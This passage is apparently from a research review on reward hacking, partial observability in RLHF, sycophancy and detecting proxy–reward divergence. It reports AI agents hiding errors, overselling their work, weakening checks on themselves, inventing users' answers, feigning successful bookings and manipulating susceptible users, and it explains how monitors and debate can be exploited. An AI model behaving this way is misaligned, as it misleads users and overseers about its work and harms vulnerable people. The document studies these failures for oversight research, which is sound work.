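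Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that models the evaluator's beliefs. The second column shows the percentage chance that the installation succeeds, and the third shows the evaluator's belief about a silent log, also as a percentage.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | Evaluator modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
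| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Show errors | Do not attempt | Do not attempt |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Do not attempt | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Produce long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the evaluator fixed three of the four cases. Ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second row too, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The theory explains the other two successes, but both were in a tiny simulated environment with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the researchers chose.

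With real evaluators, the designer would have to estimate those beliefs. Small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred returns if there is no ambiguity. The larger difficulty is that nobody holds a belief about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents the evaluator's beliefs in terms of a set of relevant features. For cases where the evaluator interprets the visible part as well as the reward model does, the paper proposes a simpler approach of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model that reads the complete record can learn to associate a hidden failure with approval, because the evaluator approved without knowing about the failure. A reward model trained on the evaluator's view cannot make that association, though it must later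 use what it learned to score complete records.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises whenever evaluators are very uncertain, including when they have seen everything that has happened but cannot predict what it will lead to.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to notice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, now long out of date. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

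The evaluators could in principle have checked everything, but they had little time. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, and they paid evaluators more for correct judgements. They sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell evaluators whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

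For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgements of this task. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table shows what changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
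|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so approval rose almost entirely because the outputs looked better. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain its results. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

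Wen and colleagues also looked at how the outputs had changed. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this study (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models for the question-answering task scored each answer without access to the passage, so they could reward persuasive arguments but could not check them. The training software also cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. As a result, the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only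 by being more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with complete passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy no longer improved at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

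According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information. If so, the experiment is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the proxy has even less information than the evaluators. It shows that answers from a model trained to score well on such a proxy can also look right to people. But it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually has access to the material an answer is about.

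### Coding agents in real use

In 2026, agents work for long periods and then report to users who often read only the report. Rogero summarises a study of how often these reports are misleading, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. The study covered 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. A language model compared what the agent told its user with the full record of the session, and a second model challenged every case the first judged severe.

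Transluce counted a session as "overselling" if the agent's messages would have given a reasonable user too favourable an impression, even though the agent had the information to give an accurate one. It counted cases as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work, occurred in 1.9%. In one session, an agent was supposed to ask its user a series of design questions, but the tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything.

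These rates are uncertain because Transluce found it hard to detect misleading omissions, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. The study also does not establish why the agents behaved this way. Training on the approval of people who read only the final report would encourage overselling, but so might other things, such as tests that reward the appearance of a finished task. The study does establish that the full record often contains evidence of a fault that a user who reads only the report would miss.

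### Inspecting a sample in full

Evaluators can respond by examining some of the learner's work completely, which takes more effort, and the rest as usual. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best balance between the two. In the CUDA example, inspecting the commands as well as the log would show whether the agent had suppressed errors.

Inspecting work in full can lead to a much lower estimate of its quality than automated tests do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues (METR, 2025). The model passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but when METR reviewed a subset of its work by hand, none of it was ready to use without changes. METR (2026) later found that project maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that an automated benchmark grader had passed.

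A modest sample is enough to discover a common fault. If 2% of sessions contain a severe fault, a thorough review of 150 random sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one. Removing the incentive to hide failures is harder. Suppose the designer of the CUDA agent scores a random share of its runs from the full record and the rest from the log, at 50% suspicion. A hidden failure scores −5 if inspected and −2 if not, while a visible failure scores −4. Hiding a failure lowers the agent's expected score only if the designer inspects more than two-thirds of the runs. If the designer inspects just 5%, a hidden failure found by inspection would have to score below −42. Rare inspections therefore deter hiding only if the penalties are severe, which makes any mistaken accusation more harmful.

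### Questioning the learner

The evaluator could also ask the learner what happened. Lang and colleagues note that this would avoid having to model the evaluator's beliefs, since the answers would supply the missing facts. But the evaluator would need some assurance that the learner reports the information it has, in terms the evaluator understands. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. If evaluators cannot check the answers and reward those that sound right, the learner is trained to optimise its answers for appearance too. The invented design decisions in Transluce's study show how unreliable an unchecked report can be.

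Li and colleagues instead use a second AI system, a *monitor*, which reads the complete record and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A *verifier*, also a language model, then checks this claim against the record. The monitor earns c points for exposing a real deception, gets nothing for correctly reporting none, and loses c points for a false accusation or a missed deception. The learner's reward is the evaluator's score minus λ times the monitor's points, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

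If the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, the learner's best policy is provably honest. The expected penalty must exceed the extra evaluation error that the learner gains by deceiving. For the CUDA agent at 50% suspicion, that gain is 1.5 points and half of the runs end in a hidden failure, so a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure would be enough. The verifier can make some mistakes, although the penalty condition then becomes stricter. A correct report scores at least c points more than an incorrect one, so it still scores higher if the verifier's average error is always below c/2.

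In experiments with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also beat the best alternatives by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task, counting only successes without deception. The advantage remained when the monitor was weaker than the learner. However, the proof assumes that the limit on the verifier's errors holds for every possible record and claim. Training will tend to lead the learner to any exceptions, and if the verifier consistently misses one kind of deception, that kind would still increase the learner's reward.

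### Helping people to judge

AI systems can also help human evaluators by pointing out possible faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. The AI critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether help improves people's judgement of disputed claims, which is related to, but different from, catching faults in a piece of work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these studies. Its five experiments with people collected 507 judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In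 a *debate*, two copies of the model argued for opposite statements. In a *consultancy*, one copy argued for a single statement, which might be the false one.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). An RLHF evaluator who reads one persuasive answer is in much the same position as someone in a consultancy. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, which helps to explain the low starting point; guessing would have given 50%. The improvement was limited, since people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after the debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

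Pooling judgements helped further. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted after a debate and their votes were weighted. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Other studies disagree about how much such help improves people's judgments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people more than consultancy did, this time in judging claims about COVID-19. AI judges playing people with particular beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage from assistance in two studies, one of which let participants check facts on the internet. Its test was harder, because a person and a model together had to outperform a model that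 was already highly accurate, or a person who simply consulted that model.

Earlier work suggests that debate could help under partial observability. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and has been less reliable when the judge and debaters had the same information. A debater can quote the hidden material, and an opponent who can also see it can expose a misleading quotation. For example, a second copy of the CUDA agent could point to the command that discarded the errors.

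It is less clear whether this advantage survives training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison of four forms of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every form became less successful as the system under oversight grew stronger.

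## When users approve of the wrong behaviour

Evaluators who see only part of a system's work can mistake bad behaviour for good, and users can do so even when they see all of it. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may be pleased when a chatbot agrees that the friend was at fault. A month later, with the friendship over, they may wish the chatbot had suggested an apology. Or they may never regret its answer, even though apologising would have been better for them.

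### Which preference counts

A designer could judge the chatbot's answer by whether the user likes it at the time, by what the user thinks of it later, or by whether it serves the user's interests. Immediate reactions are the easiest to record, as clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. Later judgements require a survey or a long wait, and the user may never learn enough to make one. Judging by the user's interests requires someone else to decide what those interests are, and that person may be wrong or overbearing.

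The user's considered judgement, made with knowledge of what happened, is the closest of the three standards to the true reward. But people can still be mistaken or prejudiced after plenty of reflection.

### When more engagement means less benefit

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model of *engagement*, or how much people use an online platform. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from the assumption that people want whatever they consume.

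The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a video or a post, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. After each item it wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing more, but it still loses W for every further item that the impulsive self consumes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. On average,

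items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants and the second covers the excess. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app. The table gives examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
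| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether an increase from five items to six leaves users better or worse off. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.71. Sessions are longest at that point, but the user's benefit is zero, and any further increase in p makes the user abruptly quit.

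Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value is 1.5 + p, so that it rises with moreishness. The user's benefit then grows until p is about 0.55, but engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.87, by which point the benefit has fallen back to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos in place of one short video would do the latter. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

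A platform can't tell from session length alone whether engagement is misleading. One warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app. The platform can also suggest a break. People who still want to watch will ignore the suggestion, but those kept there by their impulsive self may leave. If many leave, or if more users start adding break reminders to their own feeds, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

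Surveys can provide information about what users want that their behaviour does not. A platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. With the very moreish content in the table, they would want five items but consume 7.3. A survey is too small to guide every recommendation, but it can show whether satisfaction rises or falls when a change to the platform increases engagement. Comparing long sessions with short ones is less reliable. With the same content, the longest sessions are among the most satisfying because they mostly occur when the reflective self wants to stay, but the average session is almost worthless.

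These inferences depend on assumptions about why people behave as they do, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge cannot come from behavioural data alone. In their model, users also accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay might keep coming back, so a steady number of users is weak evidence that the platform is good for them.

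### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) measured the gap between engagement and what people say they want. The study, run in February 2023, recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X), whose algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share or linger. For each person, the study collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

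The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
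| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But participants said they wanted its selection only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they wanted its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for politics.

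Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm selected, but almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common in both feeds. Ranking by stated preferences can thus favour content that confirms people's views, which may not be in their interest. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

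The third feed had only about 20 tweets to draw on, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might avoid the problem more easily. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Why people approve of sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had judged every one of the posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

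In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose actions it condemned. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

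Participants also had trouble recognising sycophancy. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the non-sycophantic one. In a separate experiment in the 2026 paper, telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in the reply but not its influence on their judgement.

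The live experiment does not establish that the sycophantic advice was wrong in each case. Cheng and colleagues asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, and some may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also had no neutral chatbot. The alternative had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may partly have been reacting to its harshness.

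*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports that after short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say they chose it because it understood them best, and were no more likely to cite useful advice than those who chose another chatbot. A designer who recorded only their choices could not tell these two reasons apart.

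### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

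The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its rewards, but a made-up example shows how a moderate change in the weights can reverse an incentive. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the main reward and gains two on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and ratings 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training will make it more common.

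The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before the release, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the trial users' approval, and it released the model.

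The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's first account, called the episode "a big story" and wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

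Several features made this failure unusually easy to see. The change was large, and within two days it reached all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week. People could compare the new answers with those of the week before. They could also recognise extravagant praise without waiting to find out how the advice turned out. Users noticed the change even though OpenAI, expecting it to be subtle, had not drawn attention to it.

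The trial users had seen the same behaviour, but OpenAI mainly had their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. It later acknowledged that this data lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. A person can enjoy each compliment and still object to a chatbot that compliments everything, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. OpenAI has not said how many people complained, so we cannot conclude from the outcry that most users noticed or minded.

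People also seem to have objected to the sudden increase more than to sycophancy itself. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update, and found that sycophancy was already common across leading models. If GPT-4o had become more sycophantic gradually, users would have had no obvious earlier version to compare it with and might not have complained.

### Harm concentrated on a few users

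The GPT-4o update affected everyone, but a chatbot could also learn to behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

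In one set of conversations, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The conversations included background details that hinted at a user's character, such as being easily influenced. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice.

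We should expect this result from optimisation. Encouraging users raises approval among 2% of them and lowers it among the other 98%, so a chatbot can get the highest reward only by distinguishing between the two groups. Any background detail that reliably identifies the susceptible 2% would be enough, even if it didn't describe them as gullible, so designers might not know which users to check.

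Averages hide this harm because the harmed users are few and they approve of what happens to them. Suppose training raises the share of positive ratings from the susceptible 2% of users from 50% to 95%, while the share from everyone else stays at 70%. The overall approval rate then rises from 69.6% to 70.5%, which looks like a small improvement.

Even with an accurate measure of benefit, designers can miss harm if they look only at the average. If training helps 98% of users by one point each and harms 2% by 20 points each, the average benefit rises by 0.58 points. To see the harm, designers would have to look at the worst outcomes or at particular groups of users.

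Standard benchmarks did not reveal the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A review of conversations like those used in training would include some with susceptible users, but the reviewer would also have to recognise the harm. In the same study, language models acting as judges recognised open encouragement of drug use more reliably than subtle manipulation.

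In another of their tasks, the chatbot had to book a flight with a broken booking tool, and users gave poor ratings when it admitted the tool was broken. It learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This is harder for users to detect than a false booking, which they would discover at the airport, because someone who decides to stay at home may never suspect anything.

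Williams and colleagues designed these situations to bring out manipulation and, partly for ethical reasons, did not involve real users. The experiments therefore cannot show how often deployed chatbots manipulate people. They do show that a few susceptible users are enough to teach a model to manipulate, even one that had been through safety training and behaved well at the start in most of the tasks.

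*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on how chatbots may contribute to delusions, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that real conversations tended to continue for longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. A company that measured success by engagement would count such conversations as successes. The correlation does not show that endorsement prolonged them, since people absorbed in a delusion may both talk for longer and elicit more agreement.

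### Feedback after the outcome is known

If users approve too readily when asked immediately, designers could wait and ask them later. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tested a faster alternative, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the products' specifications. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so an assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution may get a better rating than one that admits that the shop has no such television.

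With hindsight feedback, a simulated customer first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator uses that result to judge the conversation. The assistant can no longer improve its score just by raising the customer's expectations, because the simulated result depends on the product. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer. An assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products whose simulated results are better than their real ones.

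The researchers trained one assistant with each kind of feedback, using a language model as the evaluator, and tested both with 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. Buyers could keep the item or return it. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price.

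| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a trial that relied on them would not have shown which assistant was better. After the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. On average, participants who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing.

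Hindsight works well here because the outcome is clear, arrives immediately and depends mostly on one decision. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. The results of career advice may take years to appear, and by then the designers will have replaced the model several times. A simulation could stand in for those results only if it predicted them reasonably well, and nobody could check its predictions before using them in training.

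Users never learn some outcomes. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who had turned down a suitable television would not have found out. The same is true of a traveller who stays at home because of a weather warning, or a person who never learns that an apology would have saved a friendship. Asking these people later would produce the same approval as asking them at the time.

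### When users notice

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Noshin and colleagues that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some ChatGPT users did notice it. These users' methods and the cases above suggest four conditions under which users can notice that a system is serving them badly.

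Users can notice a change only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between replies. Some users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy because it opened its replies with words such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". The fall of 0.18 standard deviations in how much people wanted Twitter's political tweets would be very hard for anyone to detect in their own feed, but Milli and colleagues could measure it because they combined the answers of hundreds of people.

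The result must also come soon enough for the user to connect it with the system's behaviour. A buyer who finds that a new television lacks 8K resolution will remember who recommended it. A person who has spent several years in the wrong career may not remember the system's advice, and many other things will have influenced the result.

Users also need a basis for comparison. Some of the ChatGPT users compared its answers with those of earlier versions, other chatbots, search results or books. Others noticed that its answer changed when they framed a question differently. Someone who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend could describe it again from the friend's point of view. If the chatbot then sides with the friend, its first answer probably just agreed with whoever was asking.

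Finally, users need enough knowledge to judge what they see. Some people tested ChatGPT on their own writing, whose quality they already knew, and could tell that its praise was excessive. But people usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer. A beginner who asks whether a business plan is sound has little basis for doubting the chatbot's praise, and would probably need someone who knows the trade to point out what the chatbot had overlooked.

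## How designers detect the divergence

Designers can examine thousands of conversations with a system, while a user sees only their own. Designers can also examine the answers the system produced in training and the score each one received. But they cannot tell from the average proxy reward that training has gone wrong, because the average rises whether or not the system is getting better. The robot hand, for example, received more and more approval without learning to grasp.

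Designers therefore need an independent measure. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software over long sessions, uses a second set of tests that the agents do not see. Strong and weak models alike came close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores could not separate good programs from bad ones. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had one.

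Hidden tests stay independent only if designers keep them from influencing training, even indirectly. If a team keeps adjusting its training until the score on the hidden tests improves, it is optimising for those tests too, and the score will gradually become too favourable.

### Comparing two scores during training

The simplest check is to plot the proxy reward and the independent measure together during training, as Gao and colleagues did for their over-optimisation curves. Designers can also track the correlation between the two. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, did this for learners in video games, robot simulations and small grid worlds. Their detector calculates the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over windows of 50 time steps. It raises an alarm if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below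 the level expected from early training, so if the expected correlation is 0.8, the alarm is raised below 0.3.

A steady correlation does not prove that all is well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured it over 30 runs of each policy and found that reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. It was lower than at the start of training, but still high. The exception was a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. (Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one there under human driving, so the answer depends on whose driving one measures.)

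Proxy and true rewards can stay perfectly correlated even as the true reward falls. Suppose three runs early in training have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 11, 12 and 13. Three later runs have proxy rewards of 11, 12 and 13 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect within each group, because the run with the higher proxy reward always has the higher true reward. But the average true reward has fallen from 12 to 2, so designers need to watch the averages as well as the correlation.

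Shihab and colleagues combined their correlation check with five other detectors for signs such as impossible scores and unusual sequences of actions. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and judged that 21.3% contained reward hacking. Of the combined detector's alarms, 78.4% were correct (its *precision*), and it caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes (its *recall*). That works out to about 480 alarms, of which about 375 were correct, and about 85 missed episodes.

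Reward hacking developed gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%, and came and went in the rest. The sudden cases took only 10 to 20 episodes to develop, and the detector took about 12 episodes on average to respond, so designers would often have received the alarm after the behaviour was established.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, and they target the kinds of hacking that made up 71% of the cases. This comparison was possible because a panel of experts had defined a true reward for every environment. A designer who could calculate the true reward at every step would simply train on it. If an independent measure were available only occasionally, these detectors would have much less data to compare.

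### Why a drop can come without warning

Designers cannot always test a few small models and predict where the trouble will start, because the true reward can drop suddenly as models become more capable. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2022 with nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, more capable models ended up with a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

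In the traffic simulation, larger networks blocked the on-ramp, while smaller ones let the autonomous car merge. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted health and economic harm but not political harm. The larger network imposed restrictions before there was much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular. In the fifth case, insulin dosing, the change was gradual. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

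True reward can drop suddenly because an exploit doesn't earn more proxy reward than normal behavior until the learner is skilled enough. Suppose ordinary driving earns 10 on both the proxy and the true reward, while an exploit earns a proxy reward equal to the learner's skill and a true reward of 0. Learners with a skill of 5, 7 or 9 drive normally, so a trend line through their results predicts a true reward of 10 for the next learner. But a learner with a skill of 11 switches to the exploit, which raises its proxy reward by one point and reduces its true reward to 0.

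*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, similarly warns that tests of smaller language models, and of the same model partway through training, give limited assurance about the final one. It also notes that the mechanisms inside a model may develop gradually even when the behaviour appears suddenly. Designers who knew what to look for might therefore get some warning.

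A model's ability to predict what its evaluator will accept may be a warning sign. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly hacked the reward only if direct questioning revealed this ability. But both the ability and the hacking appeared only above a certain model size, so a designer who tested only the smallest models would have found neither.

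Small models are more useful for predicting a hack that designers already know about. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with a known loophole in the scoring. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the loophole. To predict the onset, they built a simulator that stores the probability that the model's answer to each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, and ignores the network's parameters. The simulator draws answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities in a way learned from real training runs, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

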